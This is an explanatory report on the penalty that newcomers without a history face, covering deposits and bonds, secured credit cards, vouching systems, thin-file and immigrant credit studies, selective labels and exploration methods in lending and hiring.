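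World says it has verified about 18 million people. Porcelli thinks the European Union has a better starting point, because its member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet containing identification data unique to each person. But the wallet's current design lets a user hold several pseudonyms at one site, delete them and create new ones, so a site that relied on pseudonyms could not stop a banned user from returning. Member states must offer the wallets by 24 December 2026, but a Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said that practically no country would meet that deadline.

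### How large a bond has to be

A bond is money that a newcomer hands over and forfeits on misconduct. Honest people get it back, which they don't with an entry fee. It deters cheating when

bond × chance of detection > gain from cheating

Suppose a seller can take $200 from a buyer and disappear, and the marketplace catches 80% of such frauds. A $200 bond is too small, because the seller gains $200 and forfeits $160 on average. The bond has to exceed $250. If the marketplace catches only half of the frauds, the bond has to exceed $400, and if it catches one in ten, $2,000. If the marketplace can also recover the $200 whenever it catches the seller, the average gain from the fraud drops to $40 and any bond above $50 is enough.

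The gain from cheating includes everything the seller can take before anyone notices. If ten buyers could each lose $200 before the first complaint arrives, the bond has to exceed $2,500. A marketplace that wants small bonds therefore has to limit how much a newcomer can sell at once and hold the money until buyers have had time to complain.

A bond still costs an honest newcomer something. If the marketplace wrongly keeps 1% of honest sellers' bonds, a $250 bond costs each of them $2.50 on average. Tying up the money also costs about $5 a month for a seller who could have paid down a credit card at 25% interest, but less than $1 for one who would have kept it in a savings account at 4%.

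Bonds don't require a name or a history, and a person with twenty accounts has to post twenty bonds. But Friedman and Resnick point out that bonds, unlike entry fees, require somebody with the authority to rule that a member has misbehaved. The newcomer also has to trust whoever takes the money. In the late 1980s, some brokers took fees from Americans for deposit-backed credit cards that never arrived.

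### Credit cards with a deposit

Those cards, called secured cards, are the most familiar bond for people without a credit history, and Christopher's $200 card was one. A lender can easily work out how large a deposit it needs, because it always knows when a payment is missed. A deposit equal to the credit limit covers almost everything the lender could lose except interest and fees.

Santucci (2024), in *Secured Card Market Update*, analysed records from large American banks. In every year from 2013 to 2022 except 2016, more than half of new secured cards went to people without a credit score. In 2022 the average limit was $362, and about half of the new cards had a limit of $200.

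If all goes well, the card "graduates", meaning that the lender converts it to an ordinary card and returns the deposit. Among cardholders who started without a score, 33% had graduated within a year, compared with 15% of those who had a score, usually a low one. After 30 months the figures were about 50% and 29%. But the annual rate at which lenders wrote off accounts was also about 0.8 percentage points higher for the unscored borrowers. Santucci calls this a puzzle and suggests that people without a score vary more. Six months after opening the card, most of them had fairly good scores, but a cluster had scores around 500. The deposit lets a lender find out which kind of borrower it has without risking much of its own money.

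These figures don't prove that the card improves anyone's credit. *Top of the Class* (2024), from the Philadelphia Fed, found that graduates were generally no riskier than a comparison group with ordinary cards, but lenders had already picked out the graduates as good customers. A fair test would offer the card to people at random.

Researchers have run such a test on credit-builder loans, in which the lender holds the loan in a locked account while the borrower makes the payments, in effect building up a deposit in instalments. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product on Credit Scores*, the trial covered 1,531 members of a Missouri credit union who were interested in such a loan. Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, encouraged a random selection of them to take one. On average, the encouragement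 had no effect on whether people had a credit score or on how high it was, but people who already had loans did worse and people without loans did better.

Burke and colleagues found that the extra monthly payment caused some people to fall behind on loans they already had. This is encouraging for newcomers, who have no other loans to neglect, though a person with no current loan may still have an old credit history. People who took the loan later saw their scores rise relative to those who didn't. Because the loan itself had no average effect, this suggests that it attracted people who were already likely to improve. A lender may therefore learn something useful about an applicant with no record from their choice to lock money away.

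### When somebody else vouches

In lending, vouching is usually a guarantee, a promise to repay if the borrower doesn't. If a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting and the guarantor a 3% chance of being unable to pay, the lender's risk of not being repaid falls to 0.3%, provided the two risks are unrelated. They often aren't, since a failed family business can ruin both parent and child.

American cardholders can also let someone else use their card as an authorised user. Santucci notes that the cardholder remains responsible for the payments, but the lender reports the payment history for both people. An 18-year-old whose parent adds them to a card can therefore have a good record without ever having borrowed.

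People who vouch with their own money at stake also give the system information it couldn't get otherwise. Suppose a payment company asks established customers to risk $100 for each newcomer they sponsor, and keeps the money if the newcomer's first transaction goes wrong. With the risks in the invented pool of 10,000 applicants, sponsoring a friend they know to be honest costs an average of $2. Knowingly sponsoring a returning offender costs $60, so the offender would have to bribe someone. But sponsoring an honest newcomer whom nobody knows costs $11.50, the average for the whole pool, so vouching doesn't help that newcomer.

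Some communities rely on vouching alone. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes currencies that pay their members a kind of basic income, so a second account would bring in a second income. Members certify one another as real people, subject to time limits, a licence and rules about the shape of the certificate network.

The shape of the vouching network matters because fake accounts can vouch for one another endlessly but need real members to connect them to everyone else. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* explains that other defences use this by starting from accounts known to be honest and following short random paths of connections, which seldom cross the few links to the fakes. The method assumes that honest people are well connected. Attackers can defeat it from the edge of the network, which is also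 where an honest newcomer with a single contact is.

Open-source software projects, which publish their code and accept improvements from strangers, have recently taken up vouching as well. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, describes a system that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto built after AI tools made it easy to flood projects with worthless contributions. Previously, the effort of writing code had helped keep such contributions out. With Vouch, nobody can contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them, and contributors can also "denounce" someone to block them. Each project sets its own rules about who may vouch. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can also combine their lists, so a programmer doesn't have to win over each one separately. Finding a first sponsor is still hard for somebody with no contacts.

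### What a check does to the pool of 10,000

If a check stops nine in ten of the returning offenders and fabricated identities in the hypothetical pool, 140 of them remain alongside the 8,600 true newcomers. The share of transactions that go wrong then falls from 11.5% to 3.1%, close to the 3% among established customers.

| Check | Applicants left | Bad transactions | Share that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
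| None | 10,000 | 1,152 | 11.5% |
| Stops nine in ten offenders and fabricated identities | 8,740 | 270 | 3.1% |
| Same, but also shuts out one true newcomer in ten | 7,880 | 253 | 3.2% |
| Stops only half of the offenders and fabricated identities | 9,300 | 662 | 7.1% |
| Stops nine in ten fabricated identities, but gives every past offender one new name | 9,640 | 810 | 8.4% |

The case for replacing history is strongest in the second row, where the company can treat newcomers much like established customers without having seen any of their behaviour. In the third row, the check has turned away 860 true newcomers, but the error rate does not reflect this, so the company's figures look almost as good as before.

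The last row applies to once-only names on the day a system adopts them. The names are unlinkable, so the company can't tell which belong to people it removed last year. Every past offender gets one fresh start, and the benefit grows only as the company bans them again. Checking legal identity avoids this delay if the company knew the legal names behind the accounts it closed, but users lose their anonymity.

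### Those who can't pass

Deposits exclude people who have no spare cash. Santucci reports that new secured-card holders without a score had a median income of $36,000 in 2022, compared with $62,000 for people opening ordinary cards, and that many approved applicants never pay the deposit. People without a score usually make up a larger share of new cardholders between February and April, when tax refunds arrive. In 2021, when the government sent out stimulus payments, the share stayed high all year. This suggests that the deposit stops some people without a score from opening a card.

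Lenders can ask for a deposit smaller than the credit limit. One large bank offers a $200 limit for a deposit of $50, $100 or $200, but the bank decides which applies. With a $50 deposit it could lose $150, so it needs some other reason to trust the applicant, and an applicant with no history has little else to show. A credit-builder loan, which is paid in instalments, is easier on a small budget, but the borrower has to wait for the money.

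Identity checks exclude people without official identification. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, have none, and they expect refugees to have particular difficulty. Adler and colleagues argue that issuers don't have to be governments and could rely on biometrics or social ties instead, which might open services to people who can't use them now. They also warn that a hostile government could keep credentials from its critics. Porcelli's scheme has a similar weakness, because a state that revokes someone's identity data also stops them from getting new proofs of personhood.

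How much privacy people lose depends on the design. Porcelli reports that in American states that require some websites to check visitors' ages, one company serves more than 60% of the sites that comply, and often collects face photos, identity documents and the name of the site. Blind signatures avoid creating such a record. But they don't hide a visitor's network address, and Adler and colleagues expect some people to speak less freely anyway because they won't believe the credential is anonymous.

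Vouching favours people with the right connections. Its defenders can fairly reply that credit history does too, since the children of cardholders can start with a parent's record, but that doesn't help a newcomer who knows nobody.

A better answer to all three objections is to let newcomers choose, as YouTube does when it accepts either channel history or proof of identity. Someone without savings for a deposit may have a passport, or a friend who can vouch for them. But offenders will look for whichever option is easiest to pass. If identity checks stop nine in ten of them and vouching stops only half, a company that accepts either can expect a figure closer to the 7.1% in the table than to the 3.1%.

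A new credential can also become another record that counts against people who lack it. Adler and colleagues suggest that other users may suspect unverified AI agents of having something to hide. Grossman and Milgrom applied the same reasoning to sellers. For people or agents, this inference is sound only if every honest party can get verified. A refugee with no papers, savings or local contacts can't, and may be left with only the low starting limit.

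## Are people without a history riskier?

The argument for paying dues holds even if newcomers are as honest as everyone else. Most other arguments about the penalty depend on how newcomers actually behave, which researchers have measured best in lending. Whether people without a history are riskier depends largely on why the record is missing. American borrowers with thin files default more often than the average borrower, but recent immigrants, whose American files are also short, default less often than their scores predict. In all of these studies, researchers could observe repayment only for people who got credit.

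### Thin files and the odds of default

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) compared 301,536 credit records from June 2003 with the same people's records 18 months later. It counted a person as bad if, in that time, at least one of their accounts fell 90 days behind or a new debt collection or public record, such as a court judgment, appeared in their file.

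The staff sorted people into three groups, much as scoring companies do. People with thin files had relatively few accounts, people with clean files had, broadly speaking, no serious default on record, and the rest had at least one serious default, collection account or public record. The last column of the table, calculated from the Board's figures using Bayes' rule, shows the factor by which each type of file multiplies the odds of going bad.

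| Type of file | Share of people | Went bad within 18 months | Effect on the odds of going bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.9% | 7.4% | × 0.2 |
| Thin | 9.9% | 34.8% | × 1.4 |
| Serious default, collection or public record | 31.2% | 64.7% | × 4.7 |
| Everyone | 100% | 28.0% | × 1 |

People with thin files went bad almost five times as often as people with clean ones, but the clean group excludes known defaulters by definition. About 27% of everyone without a thin file went bad, so people with thin files were about 1.3 times as likely to go bad as other borrowers. A thin file was therefore fairly weak evidence of risk in 2003. In the invented pool of 10,000 applicants, a missing record more than tripled the odds.

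Even the figure of 1.4 reflects past misconduct as well as newness. About 8% of the people with thin files had five or more public records or seriously overdue accounts with more than $100 owing. On the other hand, somebody with two accounts has fewer chances to fall behind on one than somebody with ten, which makes the thin group look safer than it is. The Board's staff also noted that the economy was fairly strong in those 18 months, so default rates might be higher in a worse period. The figures exclude people with no record at all.

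### The same short file, two kinds of borrower

A short American credit file may belong to a 20-year-old with a first card or to a 35-year-old who moved from abroad last year. Federal Reserve Board staff could tell these groups apart because they had matched credit records with Social Security data on age and national origin. They then compared each group's repayment with what a commercial credit score had predicted.

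Recent immigrants' accounts went bad 5% less often overall than their scores predicted, and their newly opened accounts went bad over 25% less often. These are relative differences, so a group with a predicted rate of 4% on new accounts would have had an actual rate below 3%. The result for new accounts is more informative because the scores predated those accounts and so could not reflect how people had handled them.

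By contrast, people under 30 repaid worse than predicted by two of the three scores that the staff tested. For the third, VantageScore, the result depended on how the staff measured repayment.

The staff's explanation is that recent immigrants' files resemble those of young people, who tend to repay poorly. A scoring model that cannot distinguish the two groups gives both an intermediate risk estimate, which is too high for the immigrants and, on most measures, too low for the young. The estimate may still be right on average across the two groups. A lender who knew why an applicant's file was short could predict risk more accurately than the score does for both groups, although American law restricts the use of age and national origin in scoring.

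The staff tested the effect of ignoring the length of a person's history by removing the average age of accounts from the part of their model that handled clean files. Scores rose by an average of 5.4 points for people under 30 and 6.7 points for recent immigrants, on a scale that ranks the population from 1 to 100. Length of history partly stood in for age, but it also predicted default by itself, so the model lost useful information without it.

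The staff built versions of the model in which length of history could not act as a substitute for age. One used only people aged 40 or over, and another included age as a separate factor. Length of history still predicted default and mattered slightly more than before, which is evidence that the penalty for a short file is not merely age bias. In these versions, the scores of young people and recent immigrants fell, and those of older people rose.

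Recent immigrants still repaid better than their scores implied, so the staff suggested adding information to their files, such as rent and other regular bills or credit records from their home countries. This would reduce the error for good payers without discarding a feature that works for most other people.

### Following immigrants into their thirties

The Board could follow borrowers for only 18 months. Cookson and colleagues used records from 2000 to 2024 from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus. The records do not identify immigrants, so the researchers inferred immigrant status from Social Security numbers. Until mid-2011 the government issued these numbers in sequence, so the first five digits show roughly when a person received theirs. Most Americans get a number in childhood, so someone who received one at 21 or later is very probably an immigrant. TransUnion did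 the matching, and the researchers never saw the numbers.

In their March 2025 draft, Cookson and colleagues started with 18.57 million people, including 2.09 million immigrants. Their main results come from about 6 million of them born between 1975 and 1987, including 344,261 immigrants who arrived in their twenties. They reported that immigrants' scores were 20 to 35 points higher than other people's when they entered the credit market. In the December 2025 version, they compared people of the same age whose files began in the same postcode area. Immigrants' scores were on average 27 points higher at age 30 and 33 points higher at age 40.

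Immigrants' scores may be higher because only the most creditworthy immigrants get one. That could explain some of the difference at age 30, when 88% of immigrants had ever had a score, compared with 98% of other people. But by 40, about 99% of both groups had had one, and the difference in scores had grown. Immigrants also scored higher despite having shorter credit histories, which lower a score.

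Credit scores only predict repayment, so the repayment figures matter more. Immigrants with credit were less likely than non-immigrants to have a seriously overdue account at every age from 21 to 40. Cookson and colleagues also compared immigrants and non-immigrants who had the same score at 30, year of birth and postcode area. By 37, 27.2% of the non-immigrants had fallen 90 days behind on an account. The rate for immigrants was 1.4 percentage points lower, which makes their risk about 5% lower. This is close to what the Federal Reserve Board found for all accounts in 2003 and 2004.

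The immigrants in this sample are good risks on average, but they are a selected group. The sample leaves out immigrants without Social Security numbers, people who arrived as children or after their twenties, and anyone without a credit report by 2011. It also provides no evidence of how people who never entered the credit system would have repaid. Someone who has moved country, gained legal status and found work may differ a lot from an American of the same age who has never borrowed, so a lender can learn little about that American from either result.

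### Good scores and late loans

If lenders relied only on scores, immigrants should have had at least as much credit as other people. They caught up quickly in holding credit cards, but by age 37 they were 13 percentage points less likely than non-immigrants ever to have had a car loan, and 7 points less likely to have had a mortgage. The gaps remained between immigrants and non-immigrants with the same score at age 30.

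Cookson and colleagues compared immigrants born in the same year who arrived one year apart, to isolate the effect of time in the country. Two years after arriving, the later group's card limits were $1,825 lower on average, and they took nine years to overtake the earlier group's. Thirteen years after arrival, the later group was still about 0.9 percentage points less likely to have had a mortgage and 0.5 points less likely to have had a car loan.

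Lenders' caution about short histories would produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't prove that it did. Someone who arrives a year earlier also has an extra year of American earnings and may be ready to buy a home sooner. Attitudes toward borrowing may explain part of the difference in car loans. In a 2022 national survey, immigrants were 15 percentage points less likely than other people to approve of borrowing to buy a car. But lack of interest in credit doesn't explain the early years well, because immigrants in their twenties had applied for credit more recently than non-immigrants of the same age.

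### Ranking people who have no usable file

The American studies follow people who already have a credit file, so they provide little evidence about people with too little history for a bureau to score. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) studied this group in Mexico. They worked with RappiCard, a card company linked to the delivery app Rappi. Between November 2020 and May 2023, RappiCard issued about 155,000 cards to people with no credit history or one too limited to score. None of them had held a credit card before, and half were 23 or younger.

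Within a year, 22% of the RappiCard customers without a credit history had fallen at least 60 days behind. Showing that they were riskier than borrowers with a history would require the same figure for comparable customers who had one. The average revenues and costs that Chioda and colleagues list add up to a loss of about 13 pesos a month per card, even though the average interest rate was 78% a year. RappiCard had chosen these customers using informal rules, without a statistical model.

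The researchers then asked whether a model could have predicted which borrowers would default using data from outside the credit system. They trained it on 80% of the cards and tested it on the other 20%. They measured its performance by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen one who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

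The model had an AUC of 0.796, within the range of RappiCard's models for customers with a credit history. It generally did better for people who used the delivery app more. The AUC rose from 0.741 for those with two orders or fewer to 0.850 for those with 27 or more, with a small dip in the middle group. So a lender can learn about people new to credit from records made for another purpose.

But the customer's "digital footprint", which includes the phone's model and operating system and how the customer came to the app, was more useful than app orders. When Chioda and colleagues removed app orders, the AUC fell only to 0.770. When they removed the digital footprint, it fell to 0.672. This is why the model could rank people fairly well after one or two orders. It also means that some of the accuracy comes from features that are weak evidence of how a person has behaved, and the model may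 rate a customer with an old phone as riskier because of what other owners of old phones did.

The study also included only people who had a smartphone, used a delivery app, and had passed RappiCard's rules, so they were not a random sample of Mexicans without a credit history. The model's accuracy could be quite different for people whom RappiCard refused or who had never used the app.

### Invisible primes

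Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, study American borrowers who have short credit histories and low credit scores but a low risk of default, whom they call "invisible primes". Their data come from Upstart, an online lending platform whose model uses education and job history as well as credit records. Carmichael worked for Upstart. To estimate what an ordinary lender would have done, they used a conventional model that Upstart had developed with the CFPB for regulatory reporting.

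The conventional model would have turned down more than 30% of the borrowers with credit scores below 680 whom Upstart accepted, and about 60% of those with scores below 640. Upstart's returns on loans to low scorers were no worse than on its other loans. The effect was greatest for people with short credit histories and for those with advanced degrees or salaried jobs.

The paper also reports that default on Upstart's loans was about the same at every score below 700, whereas for credit cards default fell steadily as scores rose. Low scores can still indicate higher risk, because Upstart chose which applicants to accept. If it accepts applicants with a score of 620 only when their job and education look good, but accepts nearly everyone with 690, the 620s it accepts may repay as well as the 690s, even if the average person with 620 is a much worse risk. The flat default rate shows that Upstart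 was good at choosing among low scorers, but it is little evidence about the ones it refused.

The later journal version of *Invisible Primes* reports that Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. So there are good borrowers among those whom ordinary lenders turn away, but Upstart, with more data and a reason to lend, still refused at least 70% of them. Like the Federal Reserve Board's thin-file group, these applicants had some history, so they are a better guide to how short records are scored than to how people with no record would repay.

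Getting a loan may also change how risky somebody is. Upstart automatically refuses anyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 50%, so Di Maggio and colleagues compared similar applicants just above and just below that limit. Those who could borrow ended up in better financial health. A newcomer whom every lender refuses may therefore do worse later partly because of the refusals.

### Is a score from a sparse file reliable?

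FICO defends its six-month waiting period by arguing that models built only on sparse or outdated data predict less reliably. The company has a commercial reason to say so, because its rival VantageScore scores files that FICO leaves out, but the claim can be checked against these studies. A score could be less reliable in two ways. It might rank people's risk incorrectly, or the same score might mean a different risk in a short file than in a long one.

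The evidence is mixed on how well models rank people with thin files by risk. The Federal Reserve Board tested its model with the KS statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off score, between the percentage of bad borrowers who fall below the cut-off and the percentage of good borrowers who do. The model separated good borrowers from bad ones best among people with thin files, with a KS of 72.3, compared with 61.7 for files with serious defaults and 53.4 for clean files.

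That is less damaging to FICO than it looks. Some of the thin files contained several unpaid debts and others none, and it is easy to rank a person with five unpaid debts below a person with a clean file. It is much harder to rank people whose short files are all clean, as those of most honest newcomers are. Cookson and colleagues note that first credit scores take only a few different values, because there is so little information to tell people apart.

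Other evidence supports FICO more directly. Chioda and colleagues cite a study of lending with alternative data in India, by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the AUC was 0.738 for people with a credit history and 0.674 for people without one. Chioda and colleagues' own model became more accurate as people's order histories grew. Both studies' models still ranked newcomers better than chance.

The second part of FICO's claim is harder to dismiss. The same score covered immigrants who repaid better than predicted and young people who mostly repaid worse, so a score from a short file can be wrong for identifiable groups even when it is right on average. This is a reason to treat such a score as uncertain, but it doesn't show that people with sparse files are worse borrowers than people with full ones.

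### Why fraud may give a different answer

These credit findings can't safely be applied to fraud, because companies seldom publish how fraud rates compare between new and old accounts. There is also good reason to expect a different answer, since the American credit studies count people, each with one Social Security number, while a fraud system counts accounts, cards, email addresses or domains, and one person can have hundreds of those.

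Suppose 1,000 honest firms each register a web domain and keep it for ten years, so that about 100 of them register a new one each year. One spammer registers a new domain every day and abandons it the next. The spammer is only one of 1,001 registrants but registers 365 of the year's 465 new domains, or 78%. None of the domains more than a year old belongs to the spammer.

In this example, a missing history is strong evidence of risk because offenders discard their domains quickly, even though almost everyone who registers one is honest. Borrowers can't discard a credit file as easily, which is probably one reason the thin files in the Federal Reserve Board's data were only slightly riskier than the rest.

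As in the invented pool, very few fraudsters are needed to reverse a result that favours newcomers. Among immigrants and non-immigrants with equal scores, 25.8% of the immigrants and 27.2% of the others fell seriously behind. If 2% of the immigrants had been fabricated identities that never repaid, their advantage would have disappeared. Even fewer fraudsters are needed where trouble is rarer. Suppose 0.1% of established customers' payments are fraudulent and honest newcomers' payments go wrong half as often. If one in 2,000 newcomer payments came from a fraudster, newcomers would look as risky as established customers. If one in 200 did, they would look more than five times as risky.

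Lenders face this problem too, though to a lesser degree. A fraudster can combine a real Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth, and the result looks like an honest person with no credit history. Before mid-2011, a lender could check whether the year the government issued a number fit the applicant's claimed age. Numbers issued since then are random, which makes it harder to tell a fabricated borrower from a new one. The switch to random numbers also ended the period Cookson and colleagues could study.

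Even good figures on fraud by account age could be misread. If the company with the invented pool closes each account after its first bad transaction, the failure rate falls from 11.5% on the first transaction to 3.1% on the third. The rate falls only because the company has removed most of the offenders. An operator who concluded that age itself makes an account safe would be wrong about an old account that a fraudster had taken over.

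The fraud rate among newcomers also depends on how the operator treats them, since lenient treatment encourages offenders to return, as in Friedman and Resnick's model. If a shop refuses all new accounts, offenders have more reason to steal or buy old ones. A fraud rate measured under one policy is a poor forecast of the rate under another. The number of immigrants who arrive in a year doesn't depend on how generously one bank scores them, so a lender can use the credit studies with more confidence if it verifies its applicants' identities.

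## Does refusing newcomers hide the evidence about them?

The credit findings in the last section all come from people who got credit. A lender that refuses every applicant without a history never sees one of them repay or default, so its records can't show whether the refusals were a mistake. RappiCard could measure how its customers without a history repaid only because it had given them cards.

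Researchers call this problem selective labels. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, such as default, and a lender has labels only for the people it accepted. It finds out within months if it lends to someone who defaults, but it never learns that someone it refused would have repaid. Outcomes can be missing for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from the American online lender LendingClub that contain 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 refused applications.

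### How a refusal passes into the next model

Suppose the lender with the invented scorecard stops accepting people who have no repayment record. Its old data included 1,050 such borrowers, about 9.5% of whom defaulted. When it refits the scorecard to its new customers, that group is empty, and the weight-of-evidence formula divides zero by zero. An analyst has to decide how to score the group, and the easiest choice is to keep refusing them. If the default rate among newcomers then fell to 3%, the lender's data would not show it.

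Fraud systems can make the error worse by assuming that the payments they blocked were fraudulent. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates a system that never checks this assumption and trains its next model with those payments labeled as fraud. If the payment company in the invented example did the same after blocking all 10,000 newcomers, its next model would train on 10,000 payments labeled as fraud, although only about 1,150 of them would have gone wrong.

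Testing a model on past customers doesn't reveal the problem, because the old rule chose those customers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found that tests on approved borrowers give systematically wrong estimates of a credit model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

*AI-BAAM* (2025), which describes a credit score for small Malaysian businesses built from bank statements, contains a circular test of this kind. The researchers trained the score on approved applicants, then ran it on 264 rejected ones and found that none came out as low-risk. They concluded that the rejections had rested on genuine signs of risk, and that lenders could extend the score to applicants with limited credit history. But they had no repayment data for any of the 264, so the result shows only that the score agrees with the earlier decisions, which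 is much weaker evidence of risk than repayment records would be.

### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders often respond with reject inference, estimating the missing outcomes and adding them to the data. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists reweighting and extrapolation as two of the methods. In reweighting, accepted applicants stand in for similar applicants the lender refused. If a lender accepts one in four low-income applicants with short credit files, each accepted applicant counts as four. In extrapolation, the lender fits a model to its borrowers and applies it to the people it refused.

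Reweighting accepted applicants to represent everyone who applied can work if the lender accepts some people of every kind, and if those it accepts within each kind resemble those it refuses. It fails when the lender refuses all newcomers, because the weight is one divided by the chance of acceptance, which is zero for them. The lender can still extrapolate from people with a history, but only by assuming that newcomers behave like them, and whether they do is what it needed to find out.

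*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) shows how much refusals can leave unknown, using 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers (4.2%) defaulted. The default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 61%, if all of them would have. An earlier analysis applied a statistical correction to these data. The new paper, which shares an author with that analysis, concludes that the data do not identify what the correction is meant to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when lenders repeatedly retrain models with reject inference, accuracy can rise while recall, the share of target cases that a model catches, collapses.

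Records of refused applicants may not be comparable with those of borrowers. LendingClub recorded the amount that refused applicants asked for, but for the loans it issued, it recorded an amount that its credit staff may have reduced.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that the standard corrections often fail even when the analyst knows everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to help fill in the missing outcomes. That may be reasonable when doctors have each examined a patient, but a company rule against newcomers makes all its loan officers agree, so their agreement is no evidence about the applicants.

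Other lenders' decisions are more useful, because one lender might accept a person whom another refuses. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out how much of the missing information these differences between decision-makers can recover. If every lender refuses newcomers, this method recovers nothing about them.

### Accepting some newcomers to learn about them

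The direct remedy is to accept some newcomers on purpose. Suppose a lender refuses 5,000 people a year who have no history and want to borrow $500 each. The lender loses the full $500 on a default and earns about $88 when a borrower repays, so it breaks even if 85% repay. As a trial, it lends to 200 of the 5,000, chosen at random. If 80% repay, the trial costs about $5,900. If 90% repay, the trial makes about $5,900, and lending to all 5,000 at that repayment rate would make almost $150,000 a year. Because the 200 were chosen at random, their repayment rate is a fair estimate for the rest, usually within four to six percentage points.

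Bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, choose trials more selectively. They balance the gain from using what a system already knows against the gain from learning more. One family of them follows an optimism rule, also called the upper confidence bound or UCB:

score = estimate + bonus for uncertainty

For a repayment rate p estimated from n past loans, a common bonus is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Two applicants might both have an estimated repayment rate of 80%, one from a group the lender knows well and the other a newcomer.

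| Applicant | Past loans to similar people | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a familiar group | 2,000 | 80% | 1.8 points | 81.8% |
| Newcomer | 20 | 80% | 17.5 points | 97.5% |

With a cut-off at 85%, the lender refuses the familiar applicant and accepts the newcomer. It has little left to learn about the familiar group, whereas the newcomers' true rate could easily be 90%. The bonus shrinks as results come in. If newcomers keep repaying at 80%, their score falls below 85% after about 225 more loans and the lender stops accepting them. If they repay at 90%, it continues to lend to them.

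Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. For each applicant, the lender draws one repayment rate at random from the range that its data make plausible, and lends if the draw is above the cut-off. For the familiar applicant, nearly every draw lands between 77% and 83%, so the lender almost always refuses. For the newcomer, with a beta curve based on the 20 loans, about 32% of draws exceed the 85% cut-off. Both methods need a few results or an assumed prior to start from, and a lender that refuses all newcomers can get those results from a random trial.

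UCB and Thompson sampling can try too many newcomers or too few. *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (2026) models an online marketplace that decides how many unknown products to show beside established ones. In this model, both methods can do arbitrarily worse than a rule that keeps the best-known products on display and tests a moderate number of new ones at a time.

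### Who would get an interview

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied the optimism rule to 88,666 job applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

These applicants had histories, but the company lacked experience with people like them. Li and colleagues trained two models on the 2016 and 2017 interviews. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The optimism model added a bonus that grew as an applicant's details became less typical of the training data. Both then chose as many applicants from the later period as the recruiters had, and updated after every 100 applications.

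| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Optimism model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The optimism model wasn't set up to pick a more diverse group, but even a version without access to race, ethnicity or sex selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. Under the main version, the Asian share of interviews fell from 57% to 43%, while the white share hardly changed. The standard model had a higher hiring rate than the optimism model. Li and colleagues think this may be because exploration sometimes means interviewing weaker candidates early on.

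The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because selective labels affect this study too. If a model picked someone the recruiters had rejected, Li and colleagues had to infer the result from similar people who got an interview. In their example, if recruiters interview five of 50 theatre majors, and those five are better than their résumés suggest, a model will overestimate theatre majors in general. To check for this, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Strict recruiters chose no better candidates than lenient ones, so recruiters probably weren't spotting hidden quality. The study also measures quality by the company's own hiring decisions, with little data on job performance. No company has yet shown the same gains by using the optimism model live in this study's setting, and Li and colleagues note that greater diversity wouldn't last if the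 newly chosen applicants proved weaker.

### Why one firm won't pay for everyone's evidence

Lenders and employers run too few trials of newcomers partly because rivals can take the ones who do well. Suppose a lender makes a $500 loan to each of 100 newcomers and 80 repay, so it loses about $2,900. If it lends to those 80 again and 95% repay, it earns about $4,700 and ends $1,800 ahead. But if a credit bureau reports the first repayments and competitors win half of the 80, the lender earns only about $2,350 on the second loans and ends about $600 down. It therefore refuses newcomers whom lenders as a whole would profit from accepting.

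Pallais (2014) argues in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* that firms hire too few beginners unless those workers can compensate their first employer. Hiring a beginner reveals how good they are, but if everyone can see the result, the worker gets the benefit in later jobs.

Pallais tested this by hiring 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and giving each a public evaluation, either detailed or coarse. Random selection let her separate the effect of a first job from the talent that helps a person get one, which ordinary comparisons mix up. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did a detailed evaluation. Pallais paid to hire the workers, but she found that, on plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded that cost.

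Newcomers could pay for their own trial by working for low wages, but Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) report in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* that few novice freelancers do. Their survey suggests that this is because novices think employers take a low wage as a sign of poor quality, and because they are unsure of their own ability. A deposit such as Christopher's avoids the bad signal because it covers the lender's loss without lowering the price.

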